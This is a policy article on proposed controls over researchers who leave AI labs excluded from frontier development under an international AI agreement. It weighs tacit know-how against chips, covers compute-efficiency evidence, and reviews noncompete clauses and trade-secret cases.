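# Restrictions on researchers leaving AI labs barred from frontier development

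## Who would be restricted, and why

Restrictions on departing AI researchers limit where people who know how to build the most capable AI systems may work, whom they may advise and, in the strictest versions, whether they may leave the country. The issue becomes pressing in a scenario that several policy groups have sketched, in which governments agree to build and train frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day) in one joint international project and forbid everyone else to do so. Companies that had been developing these systems would stop, but their researchers would still know how to do the work, and a state that never joined the project might want to hire them.

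No such project exists, but the proposals are specific enough to identify whose work would end and what those people would know at that point.

### The project and the labs outside it

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, made an early proposal for one highly secure facility, backed by its member states, to be the only place in the world where anyone may train advanced AI. Members would order cloud-computing companies to refuse any other training run above a set size. *Taking control* (2023) restated the plan, with security clearances and recruitment from around the world. Scientists who left MAGIC would remain under non-disclosure and non-compete terms. These terms would bind only people who had worked there, not researchers at companies that the moratorium had shut out of the field.

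A more recent version, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), takes the intergovernmental satellite organisation Intelsat as its model. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can.) The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries important to the chip supply chain: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would contract one or more existing companies to build AGI. Members would bar anyone else from training a model with more than 10²⁷ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps in a training run, without the project's approval and oversight. A company that won no contract would therefore be an excluded lab.

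Hausenloy and colleagues favoured a monopoly on frontier development. They argued that testing a finished system comes too late, because dangerous abilities can emerge during training. Forethought's main argument is that a sole developer can pause for a few months at a delicate moment without a rival overtaking it. Such a developer can also hold back the most dangerous uses and more easily guard the model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a finished model. Forethought holds its conclusion tentatively and concedes that centralising the work could concentrate power and slow innovation.

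*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers a kind of ban under which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would have to give up frontier research but could keep serving their existing models. The engineers who run those services would keep their jobs, but the people training new frontier models would have to stop. Some of them would join the project, and others would move to narrow systems, such as medical imaging or fraud detection, which MAGIC would not have restricted.

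The number of researchers affected depends on how broad the monopoly is. In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, the monopoly covers only large training runs aimed at automating AI research or chip design, or at other potentially catastrophic technologies. A trusted company could get permission for other large runs, so far fewer researchers would have a reason to look abroad.

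### MIRI's draft agreement

The Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, published a full treaty text in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt, led by the United States and China, that could last for decades. It includes a globally monitored development project only as one possible condition for lifting the halt. A halt would create the same staffing problem as a joint project, but on a larger scale, because every frontier lab would be barred from frontier development.

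The restrictions fall on three things.

- On training, states ban any run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and any further training of existing models above 10²³. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site.
- On chips, states gather every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into declared and monitored facilities. They track new chips from the factory onwards and presume against selling any to non-member states.
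- On research, states restrict work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on decentralised training that could escape monitoring, and on better AI chips and ways of making them. Drug discovery, medical diagnosis, climate modelling and other specific applications stay free.

Who counts as excluded depends on the compute threshold. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so MIRI's limit would stop its developers from repeating that training run, while Forethought's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would not affect them.

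The ban on research would restrict how people use what they know, and Scher and colleagues say they are not excited about it. They propose it because limits on chips would weaken as training methods improve. They calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a cluster of that size is a poor way to train a prohibited model. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement compares such a cluster to one that a well-funded university lab might own. But better methods have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year. After three more years at that pace, the same cluster could train an equally capable model in about four weeks. Chip limits will therefore keep weakening unless the research is also slowed, and for now people do much of that research.

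The draft therefore also forbids states from assisting banned research anywhere, and provides for interviewing former frontier researchers and monitoring where they work. The paper admits that the political will for any of this is missing.

### How many people

Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff. They counted 2,708 contributors named in model announcements and technical papers: 470 for OpenAI's GPT-5, 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5, 559 for Meta's Llama 3, 199 for DeepSeek-V3, 177 for Alibaba's Qwen3 and 168 for Moonshot's Kimi K2. They nearly doubled this count because Anthropic and xAI publish no comparable lists and other companies may also have such talent.

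They also report a common belief that a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to frontier work. For support, they cite a 2025 interview with David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI lab, who estimated that there were fewer than 150 people he would give a very large computing budget to build a frontier model.

| Group | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Critical core | Hundreds | One interview |
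| Technical staff at top AI companies | About 5,000 | Contributor lists, rounded up |
| People at top AI conferences | About 70,000 | Attendance estimate |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | About 1 million | Company head counts totalling 896,000 |
| People with basic technical AI knowledge | Millions to tens of millions | Users of an AI model-sharing site, students of an online course |

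These numbers are rough. The contributor lists date from 2024 and 2025, miss anyone hired later, and do not separate the people who made the hard decisions from those who made minor contributions. Luan had in mind people who could lead a frontier effort, but a non-member state trying to catch up might also gain a good deal from someone who had only watched one succeed. Scher has since settled on tens of thousands as a reasonable overall figure for the researchers who matter. A government could deal with a few hundred people individually, but for tens of thousands it would have to write rules for whole categories of employee, and those rules would restrict many people who know nothing useful.

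### Two colleagues

Suppose Ruth and Marek work on the same training team at a company that wins no part in the joint project. The company keeps its existing models online but dissolves the team. Ruth is a citizen of the member state where the company is based. Marek is a citizen of a non-member state and lives there on a work visa tied to his job. Within a month, a lab in Marek's home country offers them both jobs.

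Ruth and Marek can each leave with the same know-how, meaning the remembered methods, judgement, and knowledge of what failed that they can take without files. If the concern is the knowledge, they are equally worrying, but their legal positions have little in common. Ruth can stay where she is for as long as she likes, and if she goes, her government can make use of her ties as a citizen. Marek may have to leave because he has lost his job, and a government that wanted to keep him from the rival lab would have to stop a foreigner from going home.

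A travel ban would stop Ruth from taking up the foreign post in person, which is the most visible way for her knowledge to get out, but it wouldn't stop her from sharing that knowledge while staying at home. She could turn down the post and advise the lab by video call. MIRI's drafters had such arrangements in mind when they described a company in one country hiring somebody in a second to operate chips in a third. Ruth could also publish what she knows, which would give it to every lab at once, including hostile ones. Or she could join a secret frontier project in her own country. Scher puts covert state programmes first among the threats he considers, since they may be good at security and may have data centres that no inspector knows about.

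### People, chips and weights

All three proposals rely first on hardware. AI chips come from only a few suppliers. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, builds the machines TSMC needs. Chips are physical objects, so inspectors can count them, monitor them and switch them off. Model weights are files that thieves can copy, but a project can secure them. Forethought suggests encrypting the weights and splitting the parts among the founding members, so that no single country could take the model.

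Scher notes that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge and hard to secure. Nobody can take an inventory of what a researcher remembers or get it back once the researcher has explained it to a new colleague. A rival that steals weights gets one finished model, but know-how may help it build the next one. The only way to control know-how directly is to control what people do, which, unlike controlling chips, affects their rights.

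The value of restricting researchers also depends on how well chip controls work. If the controls hold, a researcher who emigrates has few chips to work with, so restricting her achieves little. The pressure to restrict her grows as more chips reach the rival, because her knowledge is then worth more to it.

### The case in four premises

In a November 2025 post about states that stay outside its agreement, MIRI comes close to a full argument for restricting people. It warns of "talent flight" because so few researchers can advance the frontier that even a handful who relocate could give a non-member state disproportionate capability. The full argument needs four premises.

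1. Researchers from excluded labs carry know-how that would speed up a frontier programme elsewhere.
2. Whoever receives the know-how has the chips to use it, or can get them.
3. Restrictions reduce the transfer on balance, after counting any departures and concealment they provoke.
4. The reduction is worth its cost in liberty.

If any one of them fails for a given group of researchers, so does the case for restricting that group.

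MIRI argues mainly from the scarcity of skilled researchers, which does not show how much knowledge one emigrant takes along. GPT-5 has 470 listed contributors, so each may know only a small part of the method. But DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 each list fewer than 200, so a non-member state would not need to recruit thousands. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. Once they can do it without human experts, he argues, a covert project will need only computing power, and what an emigrant remembers will matter much less.

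The second premise depends on which countries stay outside. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese pause without wider enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years. In their draft, China is a founding member and the remaining non-member states have few advanced chips. MIRI thinks such a state would need many years of research to make up for the shortage. In Forethought's version, China is welcome to join but is not a founder. If it declined, Ruth and Marek's offers could come from a country with large data centres and experienced teams.

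Even a state with few chips could make some use of emigrant researchers. Scher cites a finding by his colleague Peter Barnett that about half of the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less than the equivalent of eight H100s to develop, which is too little for any known method to detect reliably. He adds that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. Two emigrants with a handful of chips could therefore develop promising methods but have trouble finding out which ones work at scale.

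These proposals offer little evidence for the third premise. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut total effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. The estimate covers everyone who might do such research, most of whom would obey the law anyway, so it is weak evidence about the few who would accept a foreign offer despite a ban. Announcing a ban in advance also gives those few a reason to leave before it starts.

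On liberty, Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse parts of their agreement, including the tracking of researchers. They answer that the present course is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). This supports having an agreement, but it does not show that an agreement with controls on researchers is better than the same agreement without them, which is what the fourth premise requires. The extra safety that these controls add once the chips are already guarded has to justify stopping Ruth from taking the job or Marek from going home.

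## How much frontier capability researchers carry in their heads

Two of the four premises are factual claims: that researchers from excluded labs know things that would speed up a programme elsewhere, and that the programme has the hardware to use them. A frontier model has seven main ingredients, and someone who leaves without files can take only some of them.

| Ingredient | What it consists of | What one person can carry in memory |
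|---|---|---|
| Chips | Tens of thousands of processors, with buildings and power | Nothing |
| Data | Trillions of words of filtered text, plus tasks for later training | Which sources and filters helped |
| Code | Software that keeps the chips working together | The design, but not the full text |
| Weights | Hundreds of billions of numbers | Nothing |
| Written secrets | Settings, recipes and results in internal documents | The short ones |
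| Tacit knowledge | Judgement learned by practice and hard to write down | Her own share of it |
| Team organisation | Who does what, and how groups decide what goes into the next run | Experience of how it worked |

What researchers remember is harder to police than the files they could take. A model's weights can fit on a pocket-sized drive (DeepSeek-V3's take up about 700 gigabytes), but stealing a lab's files is already illegal, and the lab can try to block it on its own network.

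Some of what a departing researcher remembers fits in a sentence, such as a setting that keeps a large run stable, or the fact that a team spent four months on an idea and dropped it. The simplest such fact is that a method works at all, and a developer reveals this by releasing the product. OpenAI's o1 showed in 2024 that training a model to reason at length worked. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, judged to match o1. Nobody has shown that DeepSeek needed someone who had left OpenAI to build it.

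### Lasers and bombs

Other knowledge is harder to pass on, because the people who have it cannot fully describe it. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy the TEA laser, a gas laser first built in Canada. He reported in *The TEA Set* (1974) that no team had got one working from published articles alone. Every team that succeeded had dealt in person with people who already had a working laser, and some teams with such contacts still failed. One reason, discovered later, was that certain electrical leads had to be short. Builders who copied a working layout got this right without knowing it mattered.

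MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that if bomb design stopped and no new generation learned the skill, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be uninvented, and anyone who wanted them back would have to do something close to reinventing them. They recalled in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner had advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy, but the laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff.

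In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article for the CIA's journal, the historian Michael Aaron Dennis writes that the United States had only 50 fully skilled nuclear weapon designers, even at the height of the Cold War. Turning an excellent astrophysicist into one of these designers took about ten years. David Luan's guess that AI has fewer than 150 key people is on a similar scale to Dennis's figure of 50. When the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, its designers had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, but their first two tests failed. One explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing. Inexperience was only part of the reason, because Livermore had also chosen unfamiliar designs and materials.

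Britain's bomb is closer to the present question because British scientists worked at Los Alamos and then went home. In 1946 Congress cut off their access to American information. Britain then had to rebuild a version of the whole enterprise, and it did not test a bomb until 1952. The Soviet Union had documents from the spy Klaus Fuchs and needed four years, slightly longer than the original Manhattan Project. Pakistan reportedly received blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two bombs from China in 1982, but Dennis thinks these hardly sped up its programme. He concludes that a programme without tacit knowledge will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but that this lack is unlikely to stop it.

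AI researchers can probably rebuild lost judgement faster than bomb designers could, because they can run a small experiment in an afternoon and have a huge published literature to start from. But many promising methods fail in large training runs, where failure is expensive, so a newcomer would gain most there from someone who had already been through such a failure.

The uninvention argument applies to the researchers themselves too. After two years on medical imaging, Ruth will be out of practice.

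### Compute against secret sauce

The nuclear cases show that know-how matters without showing how much it matters next to hardware. For language models there is a measurement. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For each they had a score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and an estimate of the computation that went into training. They got that estimate by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. They then fitted this equation:

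log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + company effect + model effect

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, after a correction for guessing. Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, enough to raise a model's corrected score from 50 per cent to 69 per cent. The period effect measures how much the whole field improved over time. The company effect, or "secret sauce", measures how much more one developer gets from the same compute than others do. The model effect covers whatever is left over.

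Dividing any of these effects by 0.79 and raising ten to the result gives the equivalent multiple of compute. The period effect for July 2024 to March 2025 is 0.692, so matching that period's scores with the methods of two years earlier would have taken 7.5 times as much compute. Researchers call compute adjusted in this way effective compute.

Across all 809 models, differences in compute explain 32 per cent of the variation in scores, and model effects explain 47 per cent. Company effects explain 14 to 18 per cent overall, and up to 34 per cent in one of the narrower samples. Shared progress explains only 3 to 10 per cent.

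Among the best models, compute explains 80 to 90 per cent of performance. Meta's Llama 2 70B led the first period and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 led the last, with about 5,000 times as much training compute. GPT-4.5 scored 2.5 higher in log-odds. Compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and company advantage 0.3, while the model effect subtracted 1.3 because GPT-4.5 used its compute inefficiently by OpenAI's standards. The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is an outsider's estimate. If it is ten times too high, compute's contribution falls to 2.1, still three times that of shared progress.

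Know-how matters much more below the frontier than at it. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15 per cent fell 50-fold over the period, with company advantage and shared progress contributing about equally. Including smaller developers, the fall was nearly 8,000-fold. The estimates put Microsoft and Nvidia at about 61 times the efficiency of small developers, and DeepSeek at only 2.3 times.

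Microsoft and Nvidia seemed, surprisingly, to lead the world in know-how because they had small models that learned from bigger ones. Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which Mertens and colleagues use as their example of an efficient small model, began as a 15-billion-parameter model that Nvidia cut down and retrained on 94 billion tokens. By the study's formula, the retraining took about 10²¹·⁴ FLOP, the same figure they list for the whole model, so they seem to have left out the compute used to train its parent. An engineer who left Nvidia would remember how to do the cutting but would not have the parent model.

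The company effect overstates what researchers carry in their heads, because it includes datasets, teacher models and the engineering that keeps a large cluster running, all of which stay behind when a researcher leaves. The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic, the labs that matter most here, are also very imprecise. OpenAI's effect is roughly ten times the efficiency of a small developer and Anthropic's is nine times, but the margins of error are too wide to rule out no advantage at all.

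One bias runs in the opposite direction, because the equation gives each company a single effect for the whole period and so counts a method that a lab discovered in 2024 among the model effects. Those effects are large. Within the major companies, models at the 90th percentile use compute 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th. Some of that spread is luck or specialisation, but some may be due to the knowledge a departing researcher has of which experiments worked.

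The study also stops in March 2025 and leaves out ten reasoning models, including o1, because nobody had good data on the compute they use while answering. Adding them makes frontier progress look somewhat less dependent on scale. The omission matters more now because reasoning models drove the speed-up that Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found in three of four measures.

This evidence suggests that a researcher who emigrates would do more to help a rival reach older AI capabilities cheaply than to help it overtake the leader. Whether that is reassuring depends on how dangerous those older capabilities are.

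### How fast a secret ages

The 7.5-fold figure also gives a rough way to estimate how many years a secret is worth. The midpoints of the first and last periods are about 1.6 years apart, so shared progress ran at roughly 3.5-fold a year. Epoch AI separately estimates threefold a year. Suppose that Ruth knows a training method that gets ten times as much out of every chip. At 3.5-fold a year, shared progress would take about 1.8 years (log 10 ÷ log 3.5) to deliver the same gain.

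The table gives the same sum for other secrets and other rates of progress, in years.

| Gain from the secret | 1.5-fold a year | 3-fold | 3.5-fold | 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3-fold (DeepSeek's advantage over small developers) | 2.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 10-fold | 5.7 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 61-fold (the largest company advantage) | 10.1 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 1.8 |

The calculation assumes a steady rate of progress, but the data do not show one. In the regression, the period effect is 0.702 in the middle period (October 2023 to June 2024) and 0.692 in the last. Taken literally, this means nearly all the shared progress came in roughly the first ten months, at about tenfold a year, and then stopped. The 3.5 figure is an average over these uneven rates, though the margins of error are wide enough that the unevenness may be noise.

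It also assumes that Ruth's method gives the same tenfold gain at every scale, which many methods do not.

A bigger problem is that the rate comes from a period when companies were racing, publishing papers and hiring one another's staff. A joint project would end much of that. If open progress slowed to 1.5-fold a year, Ruth's secret would be worth nearly six years of progress to a non-member state. Garden leave, a paid gap between employers, depends on secrets losing their value quickly, so a ban on frontier research would make it less effective by slowing open progress.

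Ruth gives her new employer a head start of 1.8 years, but that advantage doesn't necessarily end after 1.8 years. It disappears whenever other labs find her method or an equivalent. If they find different methods that work alongside hers, her employer can adopt those too and stay ahead of where it would have been without her.

Data from 2026 suggest that progress inside the leading labs may have sped up. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), released the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed the record for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Across 13 models, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards,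 about seven times as fast.

If better methods caused all of this, someone who left OpenAI in January 2026 missed far more over the rest of that year than someone who left in January 2025 missed over the rest of 2025. But there are several reasons to doubt that better methods were the only cause.

- The break is hard to pin down. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's multiple ranges from four to ten depending on how one fits the trend. Two broad indices of capability show no matching break, and Anthropic's loss curve shows a less distinct one.
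- More chips may explain part of it. An anonymous commenter, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary human research all at once, on hardware that was already waiting.
- The curve may be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that concern from the philosopher Toby Ord. He doubts it himself, but notes that OpenAI changed the way it splits text into tokens along the way and admits that its test sample is small.
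- Loss misses much of what makes a model useful. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it does not reflect the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's record as showing that its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely after pretraining.

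None of these figures separates the effect of better methods from that of more hardware, so they do not give a new rate for the table. A real acceleration inside OpenAI would put Ruth further behind her former colleagues, but it would not make old secrets public. A foreign lab that never knew the old methods would still learn just as much from her. Her knowledge loses value to that lab only as other people publish or rediscover it.

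The leading companies seem to take months to rediscover each other's advances. GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's capability index for about a year after March 2023, and the next-longest lead, o1's, lasted little more than three months. The companies that caught up had experienced teams and plenty of chips, so a non-member state without either would probably need longer.

### People who moved

Know-how can seem more powerful in individual careers than in the statistics. Liang Mong-song, a former research director at TSMC, became co-chief executive of SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, in October 2017. Two years later SMIC was mass-producing 14-nanometre chips, and in 2022 analysts found 7-nanometre SMIC chips on the market.

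Nobody can say how much of this was Liang's doing, because SMIC also had a large engineering staff, other recruits from TSMC, state money and Dutch lithography machines. His knowledge did not make up for the lack of ASML's most advanced machine, which the Dutch government never licensed for export to China, and SMIC has had to make its best chips by slower, more expensive methods. Still, rules written for AI labs would not have covered him, and his case bears on the second premise as well as the first, because an engineer who helps a country make its own chips loosens the constraint that is supposed to make AI researchers harmless there.

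In AI, Wu Yonghui left Google DeepMind in early 2025, after a long career at Google, to lead basic research at ByteDance's AI group. Yao Shunyu, an OpenAI researcher known for his work on AI agents, joined Tencent later that year and became its chief AI scientist. Both companies have released better models since, but so have most of their competitors, and both had big teams and very large computing budgets before the two men arrived. Measuring what a recruit added would require knowing how the company would have done without him.

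The famous cases are also a biased sample. People remember Qian Xuesen, the rocket scientist who left the United States for China in 1955, because China went on to develop missiles. Emigrants who joined programmes that failed are much less well known.

In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of more than 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never left China to study or work, and about a quarter had spent time at American institutions.

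Controls on staff leaving American labs would therefore probably not have stopped DeepSeek. This seriously weakens the first premise for China, because a country that trains so many of its own researchers has less need of researchers from elsewhere. The premise may still hold for smaller states. DeepSeek's staff had many skilled colleagues at home, and they could read what American labs published and study the models that Meta gave away. A state without such a workforce might gain much more from ten experienced arrivals, if it had chips for them.

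### What know-how is worth without chips

The MIRI Technical Governance Team considers it virtually impossible for a country to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware outside a coalition that includes the United States, China and their close allies. It argues that such a country would lack chip designers, factories and lithography machines, as well as high-bandwidth memory, a market that two Korean firms and one American firm dominate. The chips the country already owned would wear out or become obsolete. Renting chips from coalition members would not help much either, because members would check how their own clusters were being used.

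One can use the numbers from Mertens and colleagues to test how much an emigrant could change this. On the earlier estimate, 16 H100s deliver about 5 × 10²³ FLOP a year. By the study's figure, training GPT-4.5 took 10²⁷·⁶ FLOP. A lab with 16 chips would need about 8,000 years to repeat that run, or 800 if Ruth joined with her tenfold improvement. A lab with 100,000 H100s would need about 15 months without her and under seven weeks with her.

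The same knowledge can save a country a year of development or almost no time, depending on how many chips the country has. Whether the second premise holds therefore depends largely on whether China joins.

Even the small lab eventually becomes a risk, because better methods gradually make up for missing chips. If methods kept improving 3.5-fold a year, the 8,000-year run could be done in one year after about seven years of progress, or after a little over five with Ruth's method. An isolated state would almost certainly progress more slowly, since the 3.5-fold pace came from an industry with enormous clusters to experiment on. But there is still a reason to restrict Ruth even where chips are scarce, as long as the restriction can last for years.

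### When AI systems do the research

These estimates all assume that new methods come from people, which is becoming less true. Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026) cites OpenAI figures showing that its agents finished 23 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in March 2026 and 46 per cent in October. Anthropic's contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa argues from this in METR's *Notes* that coding agents alone have plausibly more than doubled each researcher's output there.

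Other estimates support the same conclusion with less confidence. Self-reported productivity gains range from about twofold to fourfold, but METR (2026) relays strong warnings against reading much into them. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) covers METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have been improving almost twice as fast as before. METR thinks AI probably drove much of the gain but has no decisive evidence.

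For now, agents may make an experienced emigrant more valuable. At a foreign lab, Marek could use many agents to test ideas that once needed a whole team. METR thinks it plausible that agents do well on textbook problems but can't improve the highly optimised methods used at the frontier. If so, Marek's judgement about which results will hold up in a large training run is still scarce, and he can now apply it to many more experiments.

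That changes once agents have the judgement too. Dennis describes an earlier case in biology. PCR, the standard technique for copying DNA, at first needed a technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory, and later became a machine that any laboratory could buy. If AI research goes the same way, the know-how will be in the research agents' weights, and labs will have to protect those weights to keep it. Researchers may also have less to take with them, because they will remember less about what failed if agents ran their experiments.

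A non-member state would then want agents and the chips to run them more than it wanted Ruth or Marek. It can already download some capable models, such as GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026 with open weights and no restrictions on use. Controls on researchers cannot stop a state from copying these models. The controls would matter mainly in the years before such models can do frontier research by themselves. If Scher is right that AI will be doing much of the research by the time an agreement takes effect, most of those years may be over before the controls begin.

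## Noncompete clauses and paid garden leave

Many AI researchers have already signed contracts that limit what they can do after leaving. Employers wrote these contracts to protect their profits, but a government that needed controls quickly could use them too, and courts already know how to apply them. Four types of restriction are common.

| Tool | What it forbids | How long it lasts | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
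| Confidentiality agreement | Revealing or using the employer's secrets, in any job | Often without limit | None |
| Trade-secret injunction | Whatever a judge orders, such as using certain files or working on a certain project | Until the judge lifts it | None |
| Noncompete clause | Working for a competitor, or founding one, after the job has ended | Typically six months in Britain | Compulsory in some countries |
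| Garden leave | Working for anyone else while still on the payroll | Usually up to a year | Normal salary |

To enforce a confidentiality agreement, an employer has to find out that a researcher has revealed something and then prove it. A noncompete clause or garden leave restricts where she works, which is much easier to observe than what she reveals. She could still talk to a friend at a rival lab while either restriction is in force.

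### Copied files and remembered skill

Trade secret law works best when someone has copied a file. In 2022 and 2023, Google software engineer Linwei Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages about the company's AI chips and supercomputing software to a personal account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. He was also starting an AI company in China, and told investors he could build a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

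In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit. The judge found too little evidence of that and threw out the seven espionage convictions in August but let the theft convictions stand, as Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports that he was sentenced to a year in prison less one day, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

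Prosecutors could build this case because Ding's uploads left a record. An engineer who had only read the same pages and remembered the main ideas would have left none. Even so, Ding was sentenced more than three years after his last upload. A prison term may deter other thieves, but it comes much too late to keep an AI method from a rival.

A civil suit between two AI companies bears more directly on what departing researchers remember. Elon Musk's company xAI sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025, accusing him of stealing secrets about its Grok model, and obtained a temporary restraining order against him. It then sued OpenAI, which had recruited him. Part of that complaint concerned a presentation Li gave during recruitment. According to xAI, his slides covered which training recipes had worked best and what had gone wrong in training, which is the kind of know-how a frontier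 lab would want from a new hire.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI in February 2026 and again on 15 June, this time without leave to amend. In the *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend* (US District Court for the Northern District of California), she wrote that asking a candidate about earlier work is a routine part of hiring and does not, by itself, amount to encouraging him to disclose secrets. She also found that xAI had not alleged facts showing that the interviewers knew, or should have known, that they were hearing secrets. She added that merely receiving a secret does not count as "acquisition" under the federal statute xAI relied on, the Defend Trade Secrets Act.

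The ruling addressed what xAI had alleged and left open whether Li disclosed anything. heise online's *AI secrets* reports that Li's own case and an FBI investigation were still running in June. MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026) reports that xAI appealed in August, arguing that the dismissal gives bad actors "a roadmap" for evading liability. For now, a lab in California can let a recruit describe his last project if it doesn't ask for secrets and has no reason to know it is getting them.

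US federal trade-secret law covers secrets that a person has memorised, but it forbids a judge to restrict someone's new job merely because of what that person knows, without evidence of threatened misuse. English law drew a similar line in 1916, in *Herbert Morris v Saxelby*, when the House of Lords refused to let a maker of lifting machinery keep a former engineer out of the trade for seven years. The judges held that an employer could protect its secrets, but that the skill the engineer had gained there was his own. Much of what makes a frontier researcher valuable is skill of this kind. Noncompete clauses partly make up for these limits, because they let an employer keep someone out of a job without proving what that person would disclose there.

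### What happened at Google DeepMind

London-based Google DeepMind has used both noncompete clauses and garden leave on staff in Britain. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025) described restrictions of several months for some employees, especially those working on the Gemini models, and a full year of paid leave for some senior researchers. Google replied that its contracts were in line with the market and that it used noncompetes selectively. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, said that DeepMind employees wrote to him every week asking how to escape. He had a conflict of interest because he was trying to hire such people.

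The restrictions have not kept DeepMind's staff away from its competitors. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical careers. At least 60 per cent of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 joined direct rivals, with 25 per cent going to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI.

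Zeki's figures don't show that garden leave failed. Such a clause delays a move, and the figures show where people went but not how long they waited. They also cover DeepMind staff worldwide, including those in places where a noncompete would be void. Zeki used public information on 20,900 people at ten companies, so someone on paid garden leave could easily still appear to be a DeepMind employee.

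The same data give some idea of how labs manage without noncompetes. In the third quarter of 2026, DeepMind hired about two people for each one who left, down from twelve in the spring of 2023. In 2025, OpenAI hired 5.7 people for each departure and Anthropic hired 22, although both are based in San Francisco, where they cannot enforce noncompetes. The comparison favors young companies, since a fast-growing firm will have a high ratio even if many people quit. But it is hard to conclude from these ratios that a lab needs noncompetes to keep its staff.

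### Where the clauses are enforceable

California voids almost all noncompete clauses, and in 2023 it extended the ban to agreements signed elsewhere. TechRepublic reported that some of DeepMind's British researchers were thinking of moving there for that reason. Noncompetes are therefore weakest where several of the largest American labs are based. Congress could override California's ban with a federal statute, but recent federal policy has mostly favored limiting noncompetes.

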